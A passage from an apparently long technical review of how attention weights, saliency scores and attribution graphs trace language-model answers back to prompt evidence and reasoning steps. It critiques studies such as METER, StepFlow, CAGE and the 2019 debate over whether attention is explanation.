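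The same problem affects the comparison between levels. In discovery questions, the correct option comes from the cause or effect that annotators marked in the source data, so it largely restates the evidence. In the other levels, Gemini wrote the correct option, and it describes an outcome that the passage doesn't contain. For example, one METER passage describes how the pope set up a Catholic archdiocese in Cyprus in 1196 and the new prelates seized the Greek Orthodox bishops' income. The intervention question asks what will happen if the pope makes the prelates share that income. According to the answer key, the prelates will use the payments to pressure the Orthodox bishops into publicly accepting their authority.

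The passage does not contain this option. A careful reader might still choose it, perhaps by ruling out the others, but the evidence has little that matches its wording. A low evidence-to-option score would therefore be unsurprising even if the model processed the passage perfectly.

The discovery question about the same passage suggests that some answers labeled "wrong" may be good readings. It asks why Aimery of Cyprus adopted the title of king around April or May 1196, and the keyed answer is that the pope called him king in a letter in December. The letter came about seven months too late to be the cause. In the passage, it is evidence that Aimery already had the title. Option C, that his new title led the pope to call him king, fits the passage better, but METER would count it as an error. Such items are probably uncommon, since people scored 95.8% on discovery questions.

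### Blocking the evidence

A stronger argument comes from an attention knockout, in which Li and colleagues blocked the links from the evidence to the options in Qwen3-4B. Blocking them in layers 1 to 24 reduced accuracy on discovery questions from 82.7% to 57.9%. Accuracy on intervention questions stayed at about 53%, and accuracy on counterfactual questions barely changed. Blocking the links from layer 25 onward did not change accuracy on any type of question.

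The fall of 25 points is good evidence that the direct links matter in discovery questions. General damage to the model is an unlikely explanation, because blocking the same links in the same layers barely changed accuracy on the harder questions, which had plenty of room to fall towards the 20% expected from guessing. But the model still answered 58% of the discovery questions correctly without these links. It must have reached those answers through other routes, from its own knowledge or from clues in the options.

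The knockout also shows that the size of a score is hard to interpret. The evidence score for correct answers is about a third lower on intervention questions than on discovery questions (0.1144 versus 0.1690), but the accuracy lost by blocking the links falls from 25 points to roughly zero. A researcher could not have told from the 0.1144 score alone that blocking the links would barely affect accuracy.

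The result shows that the model's accuracy on harder questions doesn't depend on direct links from the evidence to the options. Li and colleagues say it confirms that the model underuses the passage in these questions and relies on what it already knows. But the evidence may still reach the options through the question, which comes between the passage and the options in the prompt.

This route is especially plausible for counterfactual questions, which take the cause described in the passage and change its timing, participants or some other detail. The slightly higher question-to-option scores in the two harder levels are as consistent with this route as with neglect of the passage. The target position can also attend to the evidence directly, and the knockout doesn't remove those links.

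Accuracy can also miss changes in individual answers. Qwen3-4B gets about 267 of 500 intervention questions right. If the block turned 20 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right, accuracy would stay the same even though 40 answers had changed. A measure like label loyalty would detect these changes because it compares each answer with the model's original one.

A better way to test whether the model neglects the evidence would be to hide it from every later token, or delete it, and ask the intervention questions again. If accuracy stayed near 53%, the model would be answering without using the evidence. If accuracy fell, the evidence had been reaching the answer by another route.

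### Giving the model the evidence twice

If models use too little of the evidence, more of it might help. Li and colleagues added the marked evidence to the prompt again as a separate component and reported improvements of 3% for discovery, 2.5% for intervention and 4.6% for counterfactual questions. These are relative gains, averaged over three models. In percentage points, the gains are smaller:

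| | Discovery | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 82.7 → 84.8 | 53.4 → 55.2 | 45.1 → 46.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.4 → 88.0 | 63.7 → 65.9 | 53.8 → 56.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 72.6 → 75.0 | 57.4 → 57.8 | 42.0 → 44.6 |

The averages are 2.4, 1.5 and 2.2 points. With 500 questions per level, one point is five questions. The gain for Qwen3-4B on counterfactual questions may not exist, because the paper's error counts for that case add up to 278 out of 500. That is 44.4% correct, slightly worse than before.

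The evidence-to-option score rose in all nine cases, as hoped, but the rise doesn't predict the gain in accuracy. In Llama-3.2-3B, the score rose by 19% for both discovery and intervention questions, yet the model got 12 more discovery questions right and only two more intervention questions.

Some of the changes in the score are also smaller than an unexplained difference between two sets of results in the paper. Weighting Qwen3-4B's evidence scores for right and wrong discovery answers by its 82.7% accuracy should give an average of about 0.161, but the added-evidence test starts from 0.142. This gap of 0.019 is about three times the increase from added evidence, which raised the score by 0.006 to 0.148. The test's starting option-to-target score, 0.503, is also higher than the averages for both right and wrong answers, which is impossible if both sets of results come from the same calculation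 on the same prompts.

Even a clear gain would have more than one explanation. Repeating the evidence changes how much attention it gets, but it also reveals which sentence the annotators considered decisive, and finding that sentence is part of the task.

Repeating the evidence changed which errors the models made. Across the three models and three levels, irrelevant-fact errors fell from 505 to 443 and unfounded ones from 587 to 518, but reversals of cause and effect rose from 164 to 238, with increases in all nine cases. Li and colleagues suspect that the repeated evidence makes the model favour options that mention the same events, whatever their order. An option that reverses cause and effect has nearly the same words as the correct one, so a stronger match with the evidence doesn't help the model tell them apart. More flow from the evidence can therefore make this kind of error more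 common.

### What the answer position reads directly

METER traces the evidence only as far as the selected option. Other studies have scored the links from parts of the prompt directly to the target position. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) did this to explain an odd failure in models that had learned new facts.

The "reversal curse" is the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often can't complete "B is". Lin and colleagues trained six chat models on facts about invented celebrities. Some facts began with the name ("Daphne Barrington is the director of…") and others with the description ("The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is called Uriah Hawthorne"). After training on the description-first facts, LLaMA2-7B could usually give the name when asked an open question, scoring 93.6 out of 100 for overlap with the right answer. But when it had to pick the name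 from four options, its accuracy was 26.8%, about the same as guessing.

The researchers' explanation is that models start with the names in the prompt and try to recall facts about them. When the options are four names, the model tries to get from a name to its description, a direction it never learned. The same model scored only 6.5 on open questions that gave the name and asked for the description. When the researchers asked models to write down the most relevant fact before answering, the fact began with a name in 70% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the questions. In one answer, LLaMA2-13B stated that "Xavier Pendleton" had composed "Abyssal Melodies" and chose him with a confident explanation.

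Lin and colleagues used saliency scores to look for the same preference inside LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B. They computed the mean score from each name and each description to the target position, then kept the highest mean for names and the highest for descriptions. Across 5,900 prompts about real celebrities, names scored well above descriptions in the middle and later layers, whether the names appeared in the question or as the answer options.

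Keeping the highest value favors whichever kind appears four times. Names still led when the four options were descriptions, so keeping the highest value can't explain their lead. Length might explain it, because descriptions are usually much longer than names and could contribute more in total despite a lower mean per token.

The scores also can't explain the failure by themselves. A preference for names would be harmless if the model could recall the description from the name, as it can after training on facts that begin with the name. Most of the evidence comes from the open questions, which show that the model can't do this for the other facts. The scores add evidence that names are prominent when the model picks a letter.

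Researchers have since used the method outside question answering. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to rate how dangerous a scene is from a written description (*Combining Hierarchical Cognitive Process with Process Supervision for Interpretable Scene Safety Understanding*). The models label each clause of the description in turn as negative, neutral or positive for safety, then give one of five ratings from "no risk" to "extremely high risk".

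Jiang and colleagues measured the mean saliency from four parts of the text to the final rating: the original description, the clauses as the model repeats them, the labels on the clauses, and the words that introduce the rating ("Final risk level:"). In Llama2-7B, the introductory words had 60% to 80% of the total in the early and late layers. In the middle layers, the clause labels had a larger share than the introductory words, at more than 40%. When they blocked information flow, the model sometimes produced words that weren't among the five ratings. They concluded that the introductory words determine what kind of answer the model gives, while the clause labels act as anchors, much like the label words in GPT2-XL.

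They also report that attention predicts the final rating with an AUC-ROC above 0.7 in most layers, for both the clause labels and the ordinary text. This is weaker support than it seems, because the correlation may mostly reflect the number of dangers in the scene. They summed the attention to negative, neutral and positive clauses separately, then trained a small network to predict the rating from the three sums. A scene with many dangers has many negative clauses, so its negative sum tends to be large even if the model attends to every clause equally.

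The description's direct score was low in every layer, even though the description is the model's only source of information about the danger. That information reaches the rating through the clause labels, so the direct score doesn't capture it.

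## Can the scores trace an answer through a long chain of reasoning?

Most of the studies above scored models that answer almost as soon as the prompt ends. A reasoning model first writes out its reasoning, often in thousands of tokens. For the library question, it might write "Officials said the electrical system was faulty", then "The residents were only guessing", then "So the answer is B". It can then get the letter B from its own last sentence, without attending to the passage.

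The passage still affects the letter in two ways. First, later tokens attend to the internal vectors of the reasoning tokens, which hold information from the passage. A gradient captures this effect. Second, the passage changed which words the model wrote. Choosing a word is an all-or-nothing step with no gradient, so a saliency score for the final letter treats the written reasoning as fixed text. Leave-one-out can miss this second effect too. If a researcher deletes the sentence about the electrical system but keeps the reasoning that repeats it, the model will probably still answer B. According to *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (2026), existing tools tend to attribute the answer to the model's intermediate thoughts instead of the original input.

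Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, measured attention in three small models trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1. On mathematics problems, the answer tokens attended most to one another, then to the reasoning, and least to the question. Part of this pattern is due to segment length, because some early heads spread their attention almost evenly and so favour long segments. The researchers therefore also tried activation patching. They took pairs of questions, such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and whether a hexagon has 5 or 6 sides, and copied the vectors of single reasoning tokens from one run into the other. Copying the decisive token moved the model up to about halfway towards the other answer, so the answer depended on the reasoning.

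### Early studies

In 2023, Wu and colleagues compared prompts whose worked examples explained their answers with prompts whose examples gave only the answers. They used four sets of 50 questions and marked the words that mattered, such as the numbers in a sum. With explanations, GPT-J's saliency scores for those words fell on all four sets. The researchers suspected that the extra tokens diluted the scores. The scores also varied less when the researchers reworded the questions or sampled new outputs. But smaller scores tend to vary less in absolute terms, so this is weak evidence of a steadier model. GPT-J was also a poor subject, because explanations improved its accuracy on only one of the four sets.

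In *Concise and Organized Perception Facilitates Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2023) applied Wang and colleagues' score to 1,200 logic problems. They gave Llama-2-13B-Chat the premises of each proof in the right order, in a shuffled order, or with irrelevant premises added. In the ordered version, the premise that starts the proof had a much higher score for the model's first step. Each step also drew heavily on the one before it, and in one shuffled problem the model made up a premise to continue from the previous step.

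The starting premise comes first in the ordered version and usually doesn't in the shuffled one, so its position could explain the result for the first step. Accuracy does depend on the arrangement, though. On five-step problems, it rose from 35.9% to 71.9% when the researchers removed the irrelevant premises and put the rest in proof order, but these changes also gave the model much of the solution.

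### From tokens to steps

Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, adapted the saliency score to long reasoning. Their method, Step-Saliency, works as follows:

1. For each generated token t, compute a separate cross-entropy loss L(t).
2. Run a backward pass from L(t) alone to get the saliency scores of the links in that token's row, and average their absolute values over the heads.
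3. Divide the scores in the row by their sum, so that they add up to one.
4. Split the text into the question, the reasoning steps and the final summary, using line breaks and punctuation. For each pair of segments, average the scores over all pairs of tokens.
5. Average the resulting maps over all layers, or over the lowest or highest quarter of them.

The printed formula pairs the loss for token t with the attention of token t. A model predicts each token at the position before it, so if the formula is taken literally, the gradients of that loss with respect to that attention would all be zero. The code presumably pairs each position's attention with the loss for the next token.

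Giving every token its own loss avoids a problem with METER's scores, where every last-layer link that ends anywhere but the target position must score zero. The normalisation stops tokens whose losses have large gradients from dominating the average. This method needs one backward pass per token, while a single loss at the answer needs only one.

A more serious limitation is that each row covers only one prediction. While writing "Officials said", the model may pick up information from the passage that it uses 2,000 tokens later. The score omits that later use because it affects a different token's loss. A Step-Saliency map therefore shows which earlier tokens the model used to predict each next word, but not which parts of the prompt eventually determined the answer.

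### Two patterns in wrong answers

Xu and colleagues compared right and wrong responses to the same prompts in GPT-OSS-20B, R1-Distill-32B and QwQ-32B, open models from 2024 and 2025. In the lowest layers, right responses kept a visible link to the question and several earlier steps, while wrong responses drew mostly on the current step and its neighbours, a pattern the researchers call Shallow Lock-in. In the highest layers, the scores for the reasoning fell in both groups, but faster in wrong responses, whose summaries drew mainly on themselves and the last few steps. The researchers call this Deep Decay.

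Some of the difference could come from the length of the steps. A step's mean score falls as the step gets longer, so wrong responses would seem more locked in if their steps were shorter. Comparing responses to the same prompt doesn't rule this out, but adding up the shares instead of averaging them would.

The patterns could also result from the error. A model that has gone wrong may start repeating itself, and its text would then depend mostly on what it had just written.

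### Does fixing the flow fix the answers?

Xu and colleagues built StepFlow to act on this diagnosis. It changes the model's computation while the model writes. In the lowest quarter of layers, it sets a minimum, usually 15%, for the attention that a reasoning token gives to the question. If a token gives 5% to the question, 75% to the reasoning and 20% to everything else, StepFlow changes these shares to 15%, 65% and 20%. While the model writes the summary, the minimum applies to attention given to the reasoning instead. In the highest quarter, StepFlow averages the value vectors of each finished step and adds 6% of the result to the residual stream of the next step's first token.

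Accuracy rose in all 36 combinations of six model settings and six benchmarks, by 5.4 points on average. The three benchmarks shown here are AIME25 (competition mathematics), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and LiveCodeBench (programming).

| Model | AIME25 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-7B | 39.2 → 43.8 | 49.1 → 57.6 | 37.6 → 47.1 |
| R1-Distill-14B | 50.2 → 57.7 | 59.1 → 63.1 | 53.1 → 59.9 |
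| R1-Distill-32B | 54.9 → 66.7 | 62.1 → 64.5 | 57.2 → 63.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 39.1 → 46.5 | 57.1 → 64.0 | 52.4 → 62.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 62.0 → 69.2 | 65.2 → 70.3 | 70.0 → 79.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 40.0 → 48.0 | 58.1 → 63.3 | 41.4 → 50.3 |

StepFlow clearly helps these models, but the reason given for this is much less certain, because StepFlow acts on attention weights and value vectors and never computes a saliency score. The saliency maps did change in the intended direction, but raising the attention weights would tend to change them that way anyway, since an attention weight is one of the two factors in a saliency score.

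Much simpler changes can produce gains of a similar size. Adding one sentence to the prompt ("Wait, maybe using Python here is a good idea") raised R1-Distill-7B from 49.1% to 56.6% on GPQA-Diamond, although the model couldn't run Python. StepFlow reached 57.6%. This gain alone doesn't show that the problem StepFlow targets was causing the model's errors.

Xu and colleagues sorted the errors that StepFlow corrected and found that 72% involved losing an earlier result or premise, while 10% to 14% were conceptual. They conclude that StepFlow corrects errors of lost information at five to seven times the rate of conceptual errors, and argue that its gains are therefore specific to the problem they diagnosed. But the percentages are shares of the corrected errors, so they don't show how often StepFlow corrects each kind. If 72% of all the models' errors involved lost information, StepFlow would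 correct them at the same rate as other errors.

They also report that StepFlow works best in the lowest and highest quarters of the layers. They tested this by widening the two bands to a third and then a half of the layers, which changes the strength of the intervention as well as its location. Applying StepFlow to the middle quarter of the layers would be a better test.

The best evidence that steps matter comes from a robustness test of StepFlow. When the researchers placed the step boundaries at random, GPT-OSS-20B's score on GPQA-Diamond fell from 70.3% to 66.8%. That is nearly the same as the 66.7% it scored with only the change to the lowest layers, which doesn't need step boundaries. The addition to the highest layers therefore seems to help only when it follows real steps.

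Even so, this part of StepFlow is an odd remedy for Deep Decay, where summaries lose their connection to the early reasoning. It passes information from each step only to the next, and only within the reasoning. The causal link between the patterns and the gains is, in the paper's words, "suggestive rather than formally proved", which seems right.

### Passing credit back to the prompt

To connect the answer to the passage, a method has to follow the reasoning steps between them. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) does this with a framework called CAGE. CAGE can use any method that scores how much each generated sentence depends on all earlier text. For each sentence, it sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their sum, so that the scores add up to one.

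Suppose that the library reasoning has two steps before the answer, with these shares:

| | Evidence | Residents' remark | Question | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: officials said the system was faulty | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | | |
| Step 2: the residents were only guessing | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | |
| Answer: B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Direct attribution uses only the answer's own row. The evidence gets 0.05, no more than the remark about budget cuts. CAGE replaces each step with the sources of that step. Step 2 took 0.10 from the evidence directly and 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28 through step 1, which makes 0.38. For the answer, the evidence then gets

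0.05 + 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.38 = 0.45

The same calculation gives 0.30 for the remark and 0.25 for the question, and the three shares add up to one. With all the shares in a matrix A, the totals for every sentence are

A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where A covers routes with one link, A² covers routes with two, and so on.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five scoring methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. They removed prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. Across a dataset of questions that combine several facts and another of fact lists, CAGE beat direct attribution in all 40 comparisons for the two 8B models, by 11% on average. On mathematics problems, it also won all 40 comparisons, by 16%.

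The gains were smallest for the method most like a saliency score, which multiplies attention weights by a type of gradient. For Qwen 3 8B on the multi-fact questions, CAGE improved this method's result from 0.383 to 0.369, where lower is better. It improved the result for scores based on removing sentences from 0.305 to 0.230. Following the chain helped the saliency-like method, but not enough to make up for its weaker scores at each step.

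CAGE also has to make some strong assumptions. Because the shares add up to one, all the credit goes to the prompt. If the model wrote "electrical faults often close buildings" from memory, CAGE would still divide the credit for that sentence between the passage and the question. CAGE also assumes that a step passes on its sources in fixed proportions. Step 2 mixes the evidence with the residents' remark, but the answer may use only one of them.

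Removing the negative scores also hides opposition. In the example, the remark gets 0.30 even though the model mentioned it only to reject it. Walker and Ewetz found that keeping the signs made the totals unstable, because they flipped back and forth along the chain.

### Many weak routes

Following only the strongest route is often not enough. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied almost the same sum to models that reason about images. In one picture, where the important detail was an officer's cap, the cap ranked 164th among 176 image patches by direct attribution, 51st by its single strongest route, and 2nd by the sum of all routes. Its influence had spread over many words of the reasoning, including "wearing" and "badge".

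With ContextCite scores from Qwen2.5-7B, following the chain raised the share of true sources found from 41.6% to 85.7% in the agent conversations of *Tokengeist*.

In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) removed one sentence or step at a time from the question or the reasoning and measured how the probability of every later step changed. This method doesn't use attention or gradients. Across four reasoning models, dependence on the question started high, fell, and then rose again, usually between 50% and 80% of the way through the response. An average over the whole response would hide the later rise. The researchers suspect the models were checking their answer against the question.

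They also tried a version that needs less compute, which removed the attention to a step in only one layer. On school mathematics, its rankings did less than half as well as the full method's for three of the four models, and slightly more than half as well for the fourth. The test itself removed steps, which favours the full method, but the gap is large.

### Explaining the whole response

In *DeltaTrace*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain the probability of the reasoning and the answer together. They run the model on the original prompt and again with the chosen prompt tokens masked, keeping the response the same. They then divide the difference in the response's log-probability among the masked tokens.

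Liang and colleagues replace each gradient with the slope between the original and masked runs. If part of a model computes x², and masking changes x from 3 to 1, the gradient at 3 is 6, which gives a predicted change of 12. The slope between the two points is 4, which gives the true change of 8. The signed scores therefore add up to the measured difference, even when masking has a large effect. The method also works in recurrent layers, so they could apply it to Qwen3.5-9B.

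They compared DeltaTrace with FlashTrace, the method from *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, which traces importance back through the reasoning in a few rounds. On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace did better in a masking test on 10 of 13 tasks. The test favors DeltaTrace because both use the same kind of masking and the same response. A fairer comparison is how much of the annotated evidence each method found. On four tasks that required following a chain of variable assignments, DeltaTrace found 88% and FlashTrace 77%.

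However, scoring the whole response changes what the result means. In the library example, masking the residents' remark would make the sentence "The residents were only guessing" much less likely. The remark could therefore get a high positive score for supporting the response, even though it is an argument against answer B.

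## Do attention and saliency scores show what the answer depended on?

An importance score is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model's output depended on. A score can look sensible without being faithful. If a map highlights the sentence about the electrical system, most readers will accept it because they would have used that sentence themselves, but the model may have picked B for another reason. In 2019, four years before Wang and colleagues looked for anchors in GPT2-XL, researchers were already arguing about whether attention is faithful.

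### The dispute of 2019

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained small models to classify film reviews, sort hospital notes and answer questions about news stories. In most of these models, a recurrent network processed the words in both directions and produced one vector per word. A single attention layer then gave each word a weight, and the model made its prediction from the weighted average of the vectors. People commonly treated these weights as a ranking of the words by importance.

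If attention weights showed what the answer depended on, the words with the largest weights should also have the largest gradients, and deleting them should change the output most. Jain and Wallace checked this with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair. It is 1 if the rankings put every pair in the same order and 0 if they agree on half of the pairs.

| Task | Attention and gradients | Attention and leave-one-out | Attention and gradients, simpler model |
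|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30 to 0.31 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08 to 0.13 | 0.05 to 0.14 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38 to 0.47 | 0.38 to 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN stories | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Questions that need two facts (bAbI) | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

(Where there is a range, the two values are for the two classes.)

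A τ of 0.37 means that the two rankings agree on about 68% of pairs, and a τ of 0.16 means they agree on 58%. Some of the disagreement could be noise, because τ counts every pair equally. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens and so 15,931 pairs, most of them between words that hardly matter, and the order of those words is mostly noise. But noise can't explain all of the disagreement, because gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other better than attention agreed with leave-one-out, by more than 0.2 in τ on average.

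Their other argument was that very different attention weights can produce the same output. One model gave a negative film review a score of 0.01 (where 0 is negative and 1 is positive) and put much of its attention on the word "waste". Jain and Wallace kept the rest of the model fixed, searched for other weights that would give the same score, and found a set that favoured the word "was". Shuffling the original weights at random changed the score by only 0.006 in the median case. They argued that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction, so a map of the original weights is misleading.

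Serrano and Smith tested attention more directly in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019). They set a classifier's attention weights to zero in different orders and counted how many they had to remove before its decision changed. Starting with the largest weights took fewer removals than a random order, but often still more than necessary. Rankings that used gradients tended to need fewer. This is early evidence for including the gradient, as saliency scores do.

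Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation, so finding a second set of weights doesn't make the first one wrong. They also objected to changing the weights while keeping the rest of the model fixed, because the model learned the two together. When they trained complete models to give the same predictions with different attention, the new weights guided a simpler classifier less well than the original ones did. On some datasets, they found that a model with equal weights for every word did about as well as one with learned attention. Attention hardly mattered in those tasks, so they are poor tests of whether attention explains a model's predictions.

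### What carries over to today's models

The last column of the table comes from a simpler model in which each word's vector depends only on that word. Attention agreed with gradients much better in that model. In the recurrent model, the vector at "was" also contained information from the words around it, including "waste". This probably explains why moving the attention to "was" made so little difference.

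Language models mix information between tokens too. After a few layers, the vector at the last word of the library passage may hold much of what came before it. A large attention weight on that word shows which position the model reads from, but the useful information may have come from another sentence. This is a reason to be cautious with any score for a single layer, including a saliency score.

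The experiment with alternative weights is harder to apply to Qwen3-8B. The classifiers had one attention layer and one weight per word, and the researchers could choose new weights separately for each review. The classifiers also learned a single task from scratch, often one where a few words were enough to decide the answer. Qwen3-8B has more than a thousand heads, and a change in one layer alters the input to every later layer. The film-review results therefore don't show that Qwen3-8B's attention could be rearranged without changing its answers.

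### Raising attention directly

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) intervened on language models' attention to function tokens, by which they mean articles, prepositions and punctuation. Some earlier work suggests that these tokens help a model keep track of context. If so, giving them more attention might help the model predict words that depend on text further back.

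The researchers added a constant to the match score between every reading token and every function token, in all heads and layers. With the highest constant, 2, average attention to function tokens rose by between 16% and 24%. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B, and seemed to get worse in LLaMA-3.2-3B, though that last result comes from two runs. OPT-1.3B's predictions improved at some distances and got worse at others, with no overall gain.

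Two limitations weaken this evidence. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the rise in attention only for tokens five positions back, but they were looking for effects 40 to 90 positions back. They also changed every head in the same way, so helpful changes in some heads may have cancelled harmful ones in others.

The text of the function tokens did matter in one model, OPT-1.3B. When the researchers replaced prepositions with line breaks, the probability of the tested word fell by 0.088 on average. At 16 of 21 distances, it fell more than when they replaced the same number of content words. They conclude that function tokens contribute through the contents of their internal vectors and not through the attention they receive. This overstates the contrast, because other tokens can use those vectors only by attending to them. A better reading is that the models already attended to the function tokens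 enough, so more attention added nothing.

The same study tested whether models are less able to retrieve distant information because attention falls with distance. On average, a token gave 82% to 92% less attention to a token 80 positions back than to one five positions back, depending on the model. The researchers then hid four facts with invented names in unrelated text and checked whether the model ranked the right name above the other three. The models whose attention fell fastest were not consistently the worst at this. Overall capability separated the good models from the bad ones. The study included too few models to rule out a modest relationship, but the result is still a reason not to treat average attention as a measure of how much a model can use.

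### Right layers, wrong heads

Khan and colleagues compared attention with interventions inside Laya, the encoder that scores options at marker tokens. Every token in an encoder can attend to text on both sides. The researchers asked whether attention from markers to names shows where the model comes to follow a misplaced name.

Khan and colleagues divided the model into 13 overlapping windows of four layers and blocked the links from names to markers in each. Blocking tended to reduce the error more in windows where markers gave the names more attention, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Because the windows overlap, they provide fewer than 13 independent measurements, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

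Across the 448 individual heads, the correlation was 0.01, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.11. One head gave 74.8% of its attention to the names, and 21 heads gave more than 30%, but the amount of attention a head gave to the names did not predict whether it mattered.

The two correlations aren't strictly comparable. The researchers blocked only the links from the names when testing windows, but when testing heads they replaced each head's whole output with its average, which also removes whatever else the head does. The error is also spread over many heads. Removing the most important one reduced it by only 8.8 points, so the remaining heads may have hidden the effect of losing a head that reads names. The result shows that nobody could have found the important heads in Laya by looking for large attention weights, but it doesn't show that strong links from names are useless.

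Large weights were misleading for whole segments too. In the middle layers, an average of 27.4% of the markers' attention went to the question. Blocking those links in any of the four-layer windows changed how often the model followed the name by at most 2.8 points. The names received only 12.3%, even in the layers where they received the most.

Attention can be informative and still mislead, and retraining gives the clearest example. Khan and colleagues trained one version of Laya on ordinary examples and another on a mixture that included examples with shuffled names. When names were attached to the wrong descriptions, the first version followed the name on 58.8% of questions and the second on 10.9%. But layer-by-layer attention to the names was almost the same in both versions, with a rank correlation of 0.96.

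The attention weights correctly showed that the retrained models still read the names, but they didn't show that the descriptions now had more influence on the answer. When the researchers blocked the links from the descriptions, the models went back to following the name on 56% to 58% of questions.

These results are about attention in models trained the ordinary way. Some researchers train attention to mark the evidence, and those scores need to be tested separately.

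### Does the gradient help?

In *Don't Take Things Out of Context*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) found little difference between attention and saliency maps, although saliency should do better because it adds information about how the answer would change. They studied how worked examples in a prompt can distract Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for instance when the model copies a number from an example into a new problem. They compared the two kinds of map for several correct and incorrect answers. Once they set the attention to the first token to zero, the maps looked very similar, and they concluded that attention can be used in place of saliency.

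They judged the similarity by eye, in layers chosen because the pattern was clear, and gave no correlation. Some similarity is inevitable, since the saliency score is the attention weight multiplied by the size of the gradient. Take three tokens with attention weights of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.01 and gradients of size 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Their saliency scores are 0.15, 0.20 and 0.015. Both maps show two bright tokens and a dark one, but the first of the three has the highest attention weight and the second has the highest saliency. Leaving out the prompt's first token also hides the case where the two scores differ most, an attention sink with a large weight and hardly any effect.

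Attention may still be good enough for a particular job. Yan and colleagues used it to find tokens in the worked examples that had received little information from the surrounding tokens, and blocked the model from attending to them while it generated its answer. On a set of 254 algebra questions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 40.9% to 46.9%, or 15 more correct answers. Llama-3-70B-Instruct got one more question right. A gain in accuracy suggests that an approximation that takes little compute can be useful, but it doesn't show that the two scores agree.

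### The choice of loss

The best evidence that gradients contain something useful comes from translation. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) tested models on sentences whose translation depends on an earlier sentence. In "The lamp is old. It flickers", a German translation needs "sie" for "it", because the German word for lamp is feminine. The model is given versions with different pronouns and is right if it gives the correct one the highest probability.

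The researchers forced one head at a time to put 99% of its attention on a chosen word, such as the noun that the pronoun refers to, and measured the change in accuracy. For EuroLLM 1.7B, testing every head with ten kinds of link took 3,840 runs. They then checked whether gradients with respect to the attention weights could have predicted which changes would help. They scored the gradients' ranking of the changes by average precision, which is 1 if all the helpful changes come first.

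| Loss used for the gradient | EuroLLM 1.7B | EuroLLM 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the right word | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.036 |
| The same, minus that of the best wrong word | 0.444 | 0.467 | 0.544 | 0.314 |
| Difference in probability, only where the model is wrong | 0.536 | 0.561 | 0.584 | 0.451 |

The first row uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss, whose gradients were almost useless here. Subtracting the log-probability of the wrong word made them much more useful, with the same model, prompts and links. A link that makes every pronoun more likely lowers the ordinary loss without helping the model choose between them. The ordinary loss did better on a task about missing verbs, where it reached 0.356 in Qwen 2.5, compared with 0.483 for the loss in the last row.

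This is a serious concern for saliency scores based on cross-entropy, which most of the multiple-choice studies use, but it doesn't carry over exactly. Saliency scores multiply the gradient by the attention weight to estimate what would happen if an existing link disappeared. Maka and colleagues asked what would happen if a head attended more to a word, so they used the gradient alone. Multiplying it by the attention weight would have given a score close to zero to a head that now ignores the noun, however much it might help by attending to it.

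Even with the best loss, the gradient was a weak predictor once harmful changes were included. Among the changes that improved EuroLLM 1.7B's accuracy, the gradient had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the size of the improvement, compared with −0.14 for the average attention weight. Across all the changes, the correlations were 0.17 for the gradient and 0.18 for attention. Maka and colleagues suggest this is because a head that gives 99% of its attention to one word has almost none left for the others, and losing those can do harm. The gradient for one weight doesn't account for this, and neither does the plain saliency product.

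Maka and colleagues therefore use gradients to rank all the combinations of head and link, then test only the top 3% by changing the attention. For EuroLLM 9B, this takes 175 GPU-hours instead of 5,824. They still judge which heads are important from the test results, so a mistaken gradient leads only to a wasted test or, at worst, a missed head.

They also found heads that attended strongly to the right word without affecting the answer. For two such heads in EuroLLM 1.7B, they tried values from 1% to 99% and saw no statistically significant change in accuracy. They suspect other heads do the same work.

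### Choosing heads by their estimated effect

Wahba and colleagues tested the corrected formula for blocking, which accounts for the attention that moves to other tokens. For each word in an image caption, they used WISH to pick the heads with the largest estimated effect, stopped those heads from attending to the image, and measured how much the word's log-probability fell. They compared this drop with the drop from blocking the same number of heads picked in other ways.

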